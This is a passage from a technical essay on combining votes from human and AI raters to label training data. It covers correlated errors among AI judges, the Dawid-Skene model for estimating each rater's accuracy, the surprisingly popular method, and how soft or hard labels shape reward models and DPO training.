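In the example with false citations, a second rater is right with probability 0.66 if the first was right and 0.55 if the first was wrong. When raters are equally accurate, φ is the difference between these two probabilities, about 0.11. Even a correlation this small makes ten raters equivalent to about five independent ones. As the panel grows, its effective number of raters approaches 1/φ, so even a thousand of these raters are equivalent to only about nine. Nine independent raters with an accuracy of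 0.62 would have a correct majority 77% of the time, close to the 80% limit that Dietrich and List's model gives for a very large panel.

The effective number is an average over a dataset. It doesn't tell a developer which of the unanimous votes are the mistaken ones.

### Nine AI raters worth about two

Many developers now use AI models as raters, and some use several models from different companies, hoping their mistakes will differ. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether they do, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets about inference from text. In MNLI and SNLI, they said whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. A hundred people had already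 labelled each question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

Kohli also gave the nine models 1,000 comparisons from RewardBench, a set of paired chatbot responses in which the better one is already known.

To find out how well independent raters would have done, Kohli recorded how often each model confused each answer with each of the others at each of three difficulty levels. Kohli then simulated the vote on each question 10,000 times, drawing every model's vote independently from these records.

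| Dataset | Effective number of raters | Accuracy of majority | Accuracy of best single model | Predicted accuracy of majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. With that correlation, no number of models could be worth more than about 2.6 independent ones, and five models are already worth 90% as much as nine. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Removing one model made the majority vote more accurate in six of the nine possible cases.

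All nine models agreed on 319 MNLI questions, and they were right on 90.9% of them. If the models had been just as accurate individually but had made independent mistakes, their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99% of the time. Agreement was still informative, since the majority's accuracy was only 63.1% when at least one model disagreed. But a developer who set the training target to 1 after a unanimous vote would be overconfident, and one who used the margin formula would be almost as overconfident.

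Using models from different companies did little to make the panel more independent. The three most strongly correlated pairs all combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step before answering, the effective number fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes did little better. The Dawid-Skene model, which estimates the right answers and each rater's error rates from the votes alone, scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly worse than majority voting. It did best on AlphaNLI, where it closed about a tenth of the gap to the independent prediction. Weighting the models by their measured accuracy, which requires known answers, raised the MNLI score by only 0.2 points. A method that also accounted for the correlations closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench,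 but did worse than majority voting on AlphaNLI. Choosing the best single model would have worked better on three of the four datasets, though a developer needs known answers to identify it.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, are more optimistic about weighting. Their methods estimate each model's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others, and they beat majority voting in nearly all of the tests. Ai, Pan and colleagues also tried the methods on 13,886 multiple-choice questions on which at least two of four models had chosen the same wrong answer. The best weighting method did better than majority voting on these questions, but it still got only 25% right, compared with 17%.

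### What counts as a mistake, and whether people do better

Kohli's results for inference from text depend on treating the most common human answer as correct. Some of the questions are ambiguous, and on these the models may have agreed on a reasonable minority view. Of the 51 questions that every model got "wrong", 36 came from the third of the dataset where people disagreed most. But ambiguity doesn't seem to explain the whole result. On the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent raters. The effective number was even lower on RewardBench, which doesn't rely on a human majority for its answers.

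Kohli also estimates that ten human raters are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, and suggests that the problem is specific to AI models. The estimate is rough because Kohli drew ten labels at random from the pooled votes on each question instead of following ten actual people through the questions. This treats all raters as interchangeable, so it can't detect groups of people who keep making the same mistakes.

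A more serious problem for the comparison is that Kohli counts the human majority's answer as correct. If 80 of the 100 people shared a misconception, the method would count those 80 as correct and the other 20 as mistaken. It misses the shared errors that do the most damage to a majority vote, and may well make people look more independent than they are. The range of four to six is some evidence that people's errors are less correlated than those of AI models, but it doesn't measure how often a human majority is wrong.

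### Shared errors across many models

Kohli's panel had only nine members, but larger studies find the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

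Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are far more tempting than others, and two models with nothing in common might both choose the tempting one. But it makes little difference to a developer counting votes whether models share an error because they had similar training or because the question has a tempting wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues found that mistakes were more strongly correlated between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they make are more likely to be the same. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated that of stronger ones. A reward model trained on such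 a rater's votes would presumably learn to reward the mistakes that the rater shares with the models it grades.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model chose the right answer on 98.4%, but counting votes didn't always identify it.

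The most extreme case is in *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), which collected daily calls to buy or sell large US stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. When all three models made a call on the same stock in a calm market, all three calls were "buy" 97% of the time. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.03 independent voters.

The majority answer among models can still be useful when wrong answers are unlikely to coincide. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement across different models to choose among candidate answers on seven benchmarks, and compared this with taking a single model's most frequent answer over repeated attempts. When DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the candidates, agreement across models was 20 percentage points more accurate on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3.3 points more accurate on MMLU-Pro,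 a multiple-choice test. A likely reason for the difference is that AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so two models that go wrong independently will seldom give the same number.

When raters choose between two responses, there is only one wrong choice, so any two raters who are both mistaken will agree.

### Asking raters to predict the vote

If most raters share a mistake, the minority who know better may also know that they are in the minority. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use this to find the right answer when the majority is wrong. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew it as a large and historic city in that state, but the capital is Harrisburg. Giving more weight to confident people wouldn't have helped, because those who said yes were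 about as confident as those who said no.

Prelec and colleagues therefore also asked people how others would vote. Those who said "yes" expected almost everyone to agree with them, and even those who said "no" expected to be outvoted, so the average prediction for "yes" was very high. "No" got more votes than people had predicted, so the method selects it. Prelec and colleagues call this the "surprisingly popular" answer.

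Choosing the answer that gets more votes than people predicted should be correct in a model where everyone knows how people would vote if the answer were yes and how they would vote if it were no, but not which is true. Suppose 95% of people would vote yes if Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania, and 67% would vote yes if it weren't. People who are unsure will predict a yes vote between 67% and 95%. The actual yes vote is 67%, which is lower than nearly everyone predicted, so "no" must be right.

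They compare this with a second question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In the model, 67% of people say yes, and only 17% would if Columbia were not the capital.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Confidence of those who vote yes | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Confidence of those who vote no | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Average prediction of the share who vote yes | 0.81 | 0.42 |
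| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have the same vote share, 0.67, and the same confidence levels, but the majority is right on one and wrong on the other. Only the predictions distinguish the two questions, so no method that uses just votes and confidence can get both right, however many people take part.

Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge. Art professionals tended to make the same mistake of underpricing expensive works. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it cost more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Everyone knew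 that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts this shared knowledge once for each person. The method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

The method relies on some raters having the missing knowledge and on raters having a reasonable idea of how others will vote. If raters can't predict the vote and guess an even split, the result moves towards the ordinary majority. If the evidence itself is misleading, the method selects the answer that fits the evidence best, which may be wrong. In the lease example, it could correctly select response B if a few raters suspected that the court case was invented and expected everyone else to believe it was real. If nobody suspected anything, it would fail, so the limit Dietrich and List derived still applies. The method also selects an answer without estimating how probable it is, so it doesn't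 directly supply a soft label.

The evidence on preferences is thinner. In *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) asked 1,152 people to rank countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price, and in most versions of the task to predict other people's answers. When participants ranked four items and predicted a full ranking, using the predictions raised the correlation between the combined ranking and the true one from 0.13 to 0.54 under a rule that counts head-to-head wins. The gains were less reliable when people named only their first choice and predicted the most popular one, which is closer to what raters of chatbots do. The correlation then rose from 0.11 to 0.26 under the same rule but fell from 0.41 to 0.38 under another. Hosseini and colleagues suggest training reward models on such data but don't test this.

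Ai and colleagues applied the method to preferences between chatbot responses, using 16 panels of four AI models as raters. The 56,380 comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose own preference labels come from GPT-4. The surprisingly popular answer was more accurate than the majority in 15 of the 16 panels, by up to about three percentage points. For the four strongest models, the difference was negligible (72.25% against 72.21%). On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the method did worse than majority voting in all 16 panels. Ai and colleagues also prove that when models err independently, the method gives the correct answer a smaller expected lead than majority voting does.

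We can't learn much from these results about cases like Philadelphia, because Ai and colleagues inferred each prediction from how often pairs of models had agreed across the whole dataset, instead of asking the models to predict the vote. The predictions therefore couldn't reflect a model's suspicion that a particular comparison would mislead other raters. If each pair of models agrees equally often whichever response they choose, then with two responses and four raters, the inferred number of votes for a response that leads three to one can't exceed three. This version of the method therefore never overturns a three-to-one majority, and its gains on UltraFeedback come from how it settles ties.

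## Estimating each rater's accuracy with the Dawid-Skene model

To use the margin formula, a developer has to know how accurate the raters are. Developers often have no known answers to check the votes against, which is why they hire raters. Doctors had the same problem with patient records.

### Anaesthetists who disagree about a patient

Clinicians who record the same fact about a patient, such as whether the patient smokes, may disagree, and the correct answer may be unknown. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each clinician's error rates from the records alone. They applied the method to five anaesthetists who read standard forms about 45 patients and graded each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One of the five graded all the forms three times, several weeks apart.

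The model gives each rater an error table. Each row is a true grade, each column is a grade the rater might give, and each entry is the probability that the rater gives the column's grade when the row's grade is the true one. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, fitted a modern version to the same data. They estimate that when a patient's true grade was 1, the first anaesthetist gave a 1 about 86% of the time and a 2 about 10% of the time. Most mistakes were off by one grade. The combined ratings left almost no doubt about the grades of 40 of the 45 patients, but one of the others had a 60% chance of being a grade 2 and a 40% chance of being a grade 1.

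For votes between two chatbot responses, the table has two rows and two columns. It is useful when the labels A and B mark a real difference between the responses, for instance when A is always the longer one and raters recognise a good long answer more easily than a good short one. If the labels are arbitrary, one accuracy per rater is enough. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) recommends this simpler version for unordered choices, such as which of two brands people prefer.

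### How agreement reveals accuracy

Suppose two raters have the same accuracy p and err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a = p² + (1 − p)², which gives p = ½(1 + √(2a − 1)).

If they agree on 73% of comparisons, each has an accuracy of about 0.84. We can work this out without knowing the right answer to any of the comparisons.

But we had to assume that the two raters were equally good. An agreement rate of 73% also fits accuracies of 96% and 75%, or 100% and 73%. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* points out that the error rates of two fallible medical observers can't be estimated from their agreement, and argues for using three.

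A third rater gives us three agreement rates for three unknown accuracies. Let d = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for a perfect one. For any two independent raters,

2a − 1 = d₁ × d₂.

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on 74% of comparisons, Ana and Cleo on 66%, and Ben and Cleo on 62%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying Ana's two products and dividing by the third gives d² for Ana, 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so her d is 0.8 and her accuracy is 0.9. Dividing her products by 0.8 gives a d of 0.6 for Ben and 0.4 for Cleo, or accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7. If all three err independently and do better than chance, Ana must be the most accurate, because she agrees with each of the others more often than they agree with each other.

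### Fitting the model step by step

Real datasets have more raters, gaps where a rater skipped a comparison, and agreement rates that vary by chance, so no set of accuracies fits them exactly. Dawid and Skene look for the error tables that make the recorded votes most probable. Let π(k) be the fraction of comparisons on which answer k is right, and let θ(j, k, l) be the probability that rater j votes l when k is right. If y(i, j) is rater j's vote on comparison i, the probability of all the votes is

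L = ∏ᵢ Σₖ π(k) ∏ⱼ θ(j, k, y(i, j)).

The innermost product is the probability of one comparison's votes if k is the right answer. We multiply across raters because the model assumes that their errors are independent given the right answer. The sum covers every possible right answer, and the outer product covers all the comparisons.

We don't know the right answers or the error tables, so the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm estimates each from the other in turn. It uses the current error tables to calculate the probability of each answer with Bayes' rule, then updates the tables by counting mistakes, weighting each possible mistake by the probability that it was one.

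In the expectation step, we hold the tables fixed and calculate the probability T(i, k) that k is the right answer to comparison i:

T(i, k) = π(k) ∏ⱼ θ(j, k, y(i, j)) / Σₘ π(m) ∏ⱼ θ(j, m, y(i, j)).

In the maximisation step, we hold these probabilities fixed and use them to update the tables. A comparison in which answer A has a 0.6 probability of being right counts as 0.6 of a case where A is right and 0.4 of a case where B is right. The new θ(j, k, l) is the sum of T(i, k) over the comparisons on which rater j voted l, divided by the sum of T(i, k) over all comparisons rater j judged. The new π(k) is the average of T(i, k) over all comparisons.

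The algorithm needs a starting guess, commonly the vote share. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo judge 1,000 comparisons. With the accuracies above and an even prior, we should expect them to be unanimous on 510, with Ana outvoted on 110, Ben on 150 and Cleo on 230. The starting probability that the majority's response is better is 1 after a unanimous vote and 2/3 after a split one, whoever dissents. The first maximisation step then estimates Ana's accuracy as (510 + 380 × 2/3 + 110 × 1/3) / 1,000 = 0.80, Ben's as 0.79 and Cleo's as 0.76.

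These estimates are too close together, but they already put the raters in the right order. In the next expectation step, the majority's response has a 0.82 probability of being better if Cleo is the dissenter, but only 0.74 if Ana is. The new accuracy estimates are 0.83, 0.80 and 0.74. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". After the fifth update the estimates are 0.87, 0.82 and 0.71, and they continue to approach 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

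No round of the fitting procedure makes the recorded votes less probable, but the procedure can still settle on tables that are better than similar ones without being the best overall. Pullin and colleagues add that the most probable tables often contain probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as if a rater could never make a particular mistake. Treating such estimates as exact makes the answers look more certain than they are, so they recommend averaging over all the plausible tables instead.

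### When the best rater is outvoted

For each way that Ana, Ben and Cleo might vote, we can use their accuracies to calculate the probability that the response the majority prefers is better.

| Dissenter | Vote share of the majority's response | Probability that it is better |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Cleo | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Ben | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Ana | 0.67 | 0.51 |

In the last row, Ben and Cleo outvote Ana, the best rater. Ben's vote multiplies the odds that the response they prefer is better by 0.8/0.2 and Cleo's by 0.7/0.3, while Ana's divides them by 0.9/0.1. The resulting odds are 1.04, so the two responses are almost equally likely to be better. For a reward model trained on the vote share, the target reward gap is 0.69 in all three split cases. If the model is trained on the probability instead, the target is 2.7 when Cleo dissents and 0.04 when Ana does.

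Accounting for the raters' accuracies doesn't change which response wins, because the majority's response is still slightly more likely to be the better one even when Ana disagrees. Both a simple majority and the full calculation choose the better response 90.2% of the time, barely more often than Ana does alone. For this panel, the model is useful because the developer can use it to estimate how much to trust each verdict.

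### What the model needs

The results so far assume that raters err independently given the right answer. Raters who share errors agree more often than independent raters of the same accuracy would, so the model overestimates their accuracy. In the earlier example of shared evidence, raters agree with an ideal observer 70% of the time but are right only 62% of the time. Any two of them agree on 58% of comparisons, and from this the formula for two equally accurate raters gives an accuracy of 70%. This is how often they read the evidence correctly, which is higher than how often they are right because the evidence itself is sometimes misleading.

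The raters also have to judge some of the same comparisons. If each comparison gets a single vote, as in many preference datasets, there is no agreement to learn from. If a rater casts only a few votes, their estimated table may be far from the truth. Pullin and colleagues describe a hierarchical version of the model that treats each rater as a draw from a population, so that a rater with little data gets an estimate closer to the average.

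We can't tell from agreement alone whether the raters are better or worse than chance. If Ana, Ben and Cleo had accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, they would agree with one another exactly as often as before. The votes therefore support two solutions equally well, with every answer reversed between them. Han and colleagues exclude the reversed solution by assuming that every rater is more informative than a random guesser, which we can't confirm from the votes. They warn against this assumption when some raters may be giving wrong answers on purpose, and they consider a majority of such raters an open problem.

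Finally, the model requires each comparison to have one right answer. Suppose seven raters always prefer the shorter of two equally good responses and three always prefer the longer one. The model will estimate that the seven are always right and the three always wrong. It will then count the three votes for the longer response as further evidence for the shorter one, and give the shorter one a probability of almost 1 of being better. The vote share of 0.7 is a better summary when the choice is a matter of taste.

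*Large language model alignment "bias" and cultural consensus theory*, a blog post by the statistician Bob Carpenter, points to cultural consensus theory, a 1986 model from anthropology that relaxes this last requirement. It allows for several groups of raters, each with its own "truth". Carpenter suggests applying it to chatbots because people disagree about what counts as harmless or even helpful.

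### Comparisons that differ in difficulty

In the Dawid-Skene model, a rater is as likely to go wrong on an obvious comparison as on a subtle one. Han and colleagues remove this restriction with a formula from educational testing. The probability that a rater gives the right answer is

λ + (1 − λ) σ(δ(α − β)),

where σ is the logistic function again, α is the rater's ability and β is the difficulty of the item. The number δ measures how sharply the item separates able raters from less able ones, and λ is the chance of getting it right by guessing.

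They fitted 18 versions of the model to a dataset in which five dentists had looked for early tooth decay in about 4,000 X-rays. To test each version, they simulated new votes from it and compared these with the real ones. The Dawid-Skene model reproduced how often each dentist reported decay, but it predicted too many split votes. Only three versions matched the real votes on both counts, and all three accounted for how difficult each X-ray was to judge.

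When A wins seven votes to three, allowing for differences in difficulty lowers the probability that A is better from 0.97, as given by the margin formula, to about 0.74. This calculation ignores guessing and assumes that each of the ten raters would have an accuracy of 0.7 on a comparison of average difficulty, and that difficulty follows a standard normal distribution, the prior that Han and colleagues use. Seven votes for A could mean that A is better and the comparison is fairly ordinary, or that B is better and the comparison is hard enough to mislead most raters. A vote of 70 to 30 raises the probability only to about 0.80, because more votes can't show which explanation is right.

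The figure of 0.74 happens to be close to the vote share. With a different spread of difficulty it would be somewhere else.

### Weighted votes and their error rates

The Dawid-Skene calculation becomes a weighted vote when each rater has a single accuracy. With an even prior, the log odds that A is better are the sum of log(p/(1 − p)) over the raters who chose A, minus the same sum over those who chose B. Ana's vote has weight 2.20, Ben's 1.39 and Cleo's 0.85, so Ben and Cleo together outweigh her by 0.04. If all the raters are equally accurate, the formula reduces to the margin formula.

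Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, proves what the paper calls a calibrated jury theorem for votes with these weights. If the raters are independent and we know their accuracies, the weighted vote chooses the worse response with a probability of at most

½ × ∏ⱼ 2√(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)).

Each rater contributes one factor to the product. The factor is 0.6 for an accuracy of 0.9, about 0.92 for 0.7, and 1 for 0.5, so only a rater who guesses leaves the product unchanged. A rater with an accuracy of 0.3 also contributes about 0.92, because log(p/(1 − p)) is then negative and the vote counts for the other response. Raters who are worse than chance don't help in Condorcet's theorem, but they do here, as long as they are known to be worse than chance. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the limit is 0.22, more than twice their actual error rate of 0.098. The limit is loose for a small panel, but it shows that errors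 become exponentially rarer as informative raters join.

Li's theorem assumes the accuracies are known, but the Dawid-Skene method has to estimate them. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) notes that the method had long lacked a theoretical guarantee, and proves that a version of the EM algorithm also has an exponentially small error rate. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, then found exactly how fast the best possible error rate falls. To reach an error rate of ε, a developer needs more than log(1/ε)/I raters, where I measures how informative the average rater is. For two-way votes with a single accuracy p per rater, each rater's contribution to I is −log(2√(p(1 − p))), which is Li's factor in another form. Reaching an error rate of 1% then takes about 9 raters per comparison if their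 accuracy is 0.9, about 53 if it is 0.7, and more than 900 if it is 0.55.

The EM algorithm achieves this rate if it starts from good enough estimates. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) mentions a two-stage procedure that gets its starting values from spectral methods, a form of matrix calculation, and comes close to the best rate.

All these results assume that the model describes the raters correctly. Li's experiments suggest how much is lost when it doesn't. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 response pairs with objectively correct answers, 38 AI raters voted on which response was better. The Dawid-Skene model was right 70.9% of the time and majority voting 70.4%. On RewardBench, with 104 raters, the figures were 92.7% and 90.2%.

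Li also scored the probabilities by log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better, and giving every response a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69. On JudgeBench, the vote share scored 0.57 and the Dawid-Skene probability scored 1.68. The vote share also did better on RewardBench, scoring 0.35 against 0.47, although the Dawid-Skene model did better there on squared error, which penalises confident mistakes less. The model's log loss is probably poor because it treats dozens of AI raters as independent when their errors overlap, so its probabilities are too extreme when many raters make the same mistake.

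Li corrects the probabilities afterwards, using comparisons with known answers. After this correction, the Dawid-Skene model has a reported log loss of 0.014 on JudgeBench. That would mean the model typically gives the right response a probability of nearly 99%, which is hard to reconcile with a panel whose verdicts are right 71% of the time. Rescaling one score can't normally add that much information, so it would be unwise to rely on this figure without knowing where the extra information comes from.

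### Training chatbots on estimated reliability

Some developers now estimate raters' reliability as part of training. They often start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but calculates the reward gap from how far training has shifted the chatbot's probabilities toward one response over the other.

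Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, add an EM algorithm to DPO and three similar methods. They assume that each comparison has a "noise-free" preference and that each rater's vote matches it with some probability η, the rater's reliability. Let p be the probability that the chatbot, in its current state, gives to the response the rater chose. The expectation step calculates the probability that the vote is correct:

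w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

The maximisation step trains the chatbot with w as a soft label and resets η to the average w of that rater's votes.

The original Dawid-Skene model uses the other raters' votes on the same comparison as evidence for or against each vote. RE-PO uses the chatbot's own prediction instead. This makes the method usable when each comparison has only one vote, but it also means that a rater's estimated accuracy depends on how well their votes match the chatbot's predictions.

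Suppose a rater has a reliability of 0.9. If the chatbot gives the two responses equal probability, w is also 0.9. If it gives the rater's choice a probability p of only 0.01, w falls to 0.08. The slope of the loss is p − w, so its size for this vote is 0.07, compared with 0.99 for a hard label. The training step still goes towards the rater's choice, because w is greater than p whenever the rater's estimated reliability is above one half. Cao and colleagues describe a low w as reversing the step, towards the response the rater rejected, but this happens only when the estimated reliability is below one half.

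This treatment seems right in some cases. One prompt asked for the topic of a text and told the chatbot to answer with only a number. Both responses began with the correct number, 13, for a film. The preferred response then added a long series of invented exercises, several with wrong answers, while the rejected one added one line of explanation. RE-PO gave this label a probability of 0.037.

Cao and colleagues tested the trained chatbots on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a chatbot's answers with those of a reference model. When the training data was MultiPref, a dataset with votes from 227 identified human raters, RE-PO raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1%, and Mistral-7B's from 28.8% to 31.8%.

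The largest gain in win rate, from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B, came from a different dataset that doesn't identify its raters. Cao and colleagues treated all its votes as the work of a single rater, so the gain can't have come from learning which raters are more accurate. The gain also depended on the starting value of η. The win rate was 35.5% with a starting value of 0.9, but between 30.9% and 31.4% with the other three values they tried.

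*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong et al., 2026) stays closer to the original model. Before the chatbot's training begins, its method, RGPO, fits a Dawid-Skene error table for every rater, with "tie" as a third possible answer. RGPO takes the most probable answer to each comparison as a hard label, drops the comparisons labeled as ties, and gives more weight to those on which reliable raters agree.

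Huang and colleagues calculate this weight from a new vote share, in which each vote counts in proportion to the rater's reliability, rather than from the posterior probability. The weight is higher when the share is further from an even split. If Ben and Cleo outvote Ana, the vote share is 1.5/2.4, or 0.63, while the posterior probability is 0.51. With Huang and colleagues' preferred setting, an evenly split comparison gets a weight of 0.50, a seven-to-three split among equally reliable raters 0.56, and a unanimous vote 0.88. So RGPO estimates the probability that a response is better, but its training uses only which response won and the modified vote share.

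On MultiPref with DPO, RGPO raised Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 43.7% to 46.6%. But Qwen2.5-7B's Arena-Hard score fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Most of Llama's improvement came from the estimated labels. Its AlpacaEval win rate was 37.5% without the extra weighting and 35.8% without the reliability estimates.

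### Closer to the truth or to the typical rater

These results show that an AI judge preferred the new chatbots' answers. Neither paper checks its estimated labels against known right answers, so we can't tell whether the raters given the most weight were the most accurate or just the most typical. Cao and colleagues repeated the MultiPref test with a different AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and RE-PO still came out ahead. This makes it less likely that the gains reflect one judge's quirks, but AI raters from different companies share many errors, as Kohli's panel of nine showed.

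Part of RGPO's gain may come from dropping comparisons. It labels 29% of the comparisons in MultiPref as ties, compared with 12% when all raters count equally. But when Huang and colleagues removed the comparisons that raters were least confident about, the AlpacaEval win rate rose only from 35.6% to 36.1%, so the estimates seem to do more than remove doubtful cases. A chatbot may also learn more easily from labels that all reflect the same taste, even if that taste is a poor guide to quality.

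The reliability scores are hard to interpret. In RE-PO, low scores went to raters who were "systematically inconsistent with the model's evolving preferences". These raters might be careless, or they might be right where the chatbot is wrong. Cao and colleagues prove that their estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the chatbot's predictions are already perfectly calibrated, which is a strong assumption for a chatbot that still needs training. They also treated GPT-4o's preferences as the truth, reversed some labels at random and found that RE-PO estimated the amount of noise accurately. But random reversals are independent mistakes, which are the easiest kind to detect. In RGPO, the raters with the lowest scores on MultiPref were mostly people who had judged very few comparisons.

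The model can assign low accuracy to a minority of raters who are correct. Suppose seven ordinary raters and three lawyers judge many pairs of answers to legal questions. On 80% of the pairs, nothing is misleading and every rater is right 90% of the time. On the other 20%, the worse answer cites an invented court case. The lawyers are still right 90% of the time on these pairs, but the ordinary raters are right only 10% of the time. Overall, the lawyers' true accuracy is 90% and the ordinary raters' is 74%.

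With enough votes, the Dawid-Skene model would almost exactly reverse these figures. The seven ordinary raters agree with one another on every kind of pair, so the model treats their usual answer as correct and counts the lawyers as wrong whenever they object to an invented case. If all seven ordinary raters then choose A and all three lawyers choose B, the vote share of A is 0.7 and the model's estimate of the probability that A is better is almost 1, while the true probability is less than 0.01.

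Even if the developer tested every rater on questions with known answers and entered their true accuracies, the model would still give A a probability of 0.67, because it would treat the votes of seven raters misled by the same citation as independent evidence. To correct this, the developer would have to fit separate error tables for pairs with citations and let the ordinary raters' accuracy fall below chance on those pairs, which the usual safeguard against reversed answers prevents.

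## Training experiments with soft and hard labels

A developer who has estimated the raters' accuracy can calculate the probability that a response is better. If the developer trains the reward model on that probability instead of the vote share, the gap between two responses' rewards reflects how likely one is to be better. But the developer then trains the chatbot as if the gap measured how much better that response is.

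### What each target does to the chatbot

Suppose ten independent raters, each with an accuracy of 0.7, split seven to three between two responses that were equally likely to be better before the vote. Using the vote share as the training label sets a target reward gap of 0.85 between the responses, while using the posterior probability that the majority's choice is better sets a gap of 3.4. A hard majority label sets no finite gap.

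To see what these gaps do to the chatbot, let π₀(y) be the probability that it wrote response y to a given prompt before this stage of training, and π(y) the probability afterwards. Training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − τ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the chatbot has drifted from its starting point, and τ is again the penalty weight. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* gives the standard solution:

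π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can check this by solving the formula for r(y) and substituting it into the objective, which then becomes τ log Z minus τ times the KL divergence between π and π*. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so π* is the best the chatbot can do. When we divide the formula for A by the formula for B, Z cancels, which leaves the multiplier e^(Δ/τ) for the odds of writing A over B.

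With a penalty weight of 1, the three targets have these effects:

| Target | Value | Reward gap | Change in the odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 0.70 | 0.85 | 2.3 times |
| Posterior probability | 0.97 | 3.4 | 30 times |
| Majority label | 1 | No finite gap | Grows without limit |

If the chatbot starts out equally likely to write A and B, then after training on the vote share it writes A in 70% of the cases where it writes one of the two. After training on the posterior, the figure is 97%. The developer may want 70% for the goldfish poems, but for 17 × 24 it means the chatbot still gives the wrong product three times in ten, so the posterior looks clearly better there.

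The posterior has a different fault, because stronger evidence that A is better produces a larger gap, even if A is only slightly better. Suppose A differs from B only in a corrected spelling mistake, and ten raters with an accuracy of 0.9 all prefer A. The posterior then gives a gap of 22. On another prompt, A gives a safe dose of a medicine and B a dangerous one, but the raters have an accuracy of only 0.55 and prefer A by six votes to four, so the gap is 0.40. Training would favor the spelling correction far more strongly than the safe dose. Using the vote share doesn't solve this problem, since a unanimous vote gives no finite gap.

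A gap that measured expected improvement would be limited by how much better the right answer is. If the right answer is worth v points more than the wrong one, and A is right with probability q, choosing A over B gains v(2q − 1) points on average. With q = 0.97 this is 0.94v, and it never exceeds v, however many raters agree. The developer would have to choose v, because the votes don't measure how serious the mistake is, and it could be anything from a misspelling to a drug overdose.

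### Majority labels and single votes

The term "hard label" covers two practices with very different results. A developer with a seven-to-three vote can record one training example, "A won". Or the developer can keep the ten votes as ten examples, seven in which A won and three in which B won. Each example then has a hard label, but the average loss is

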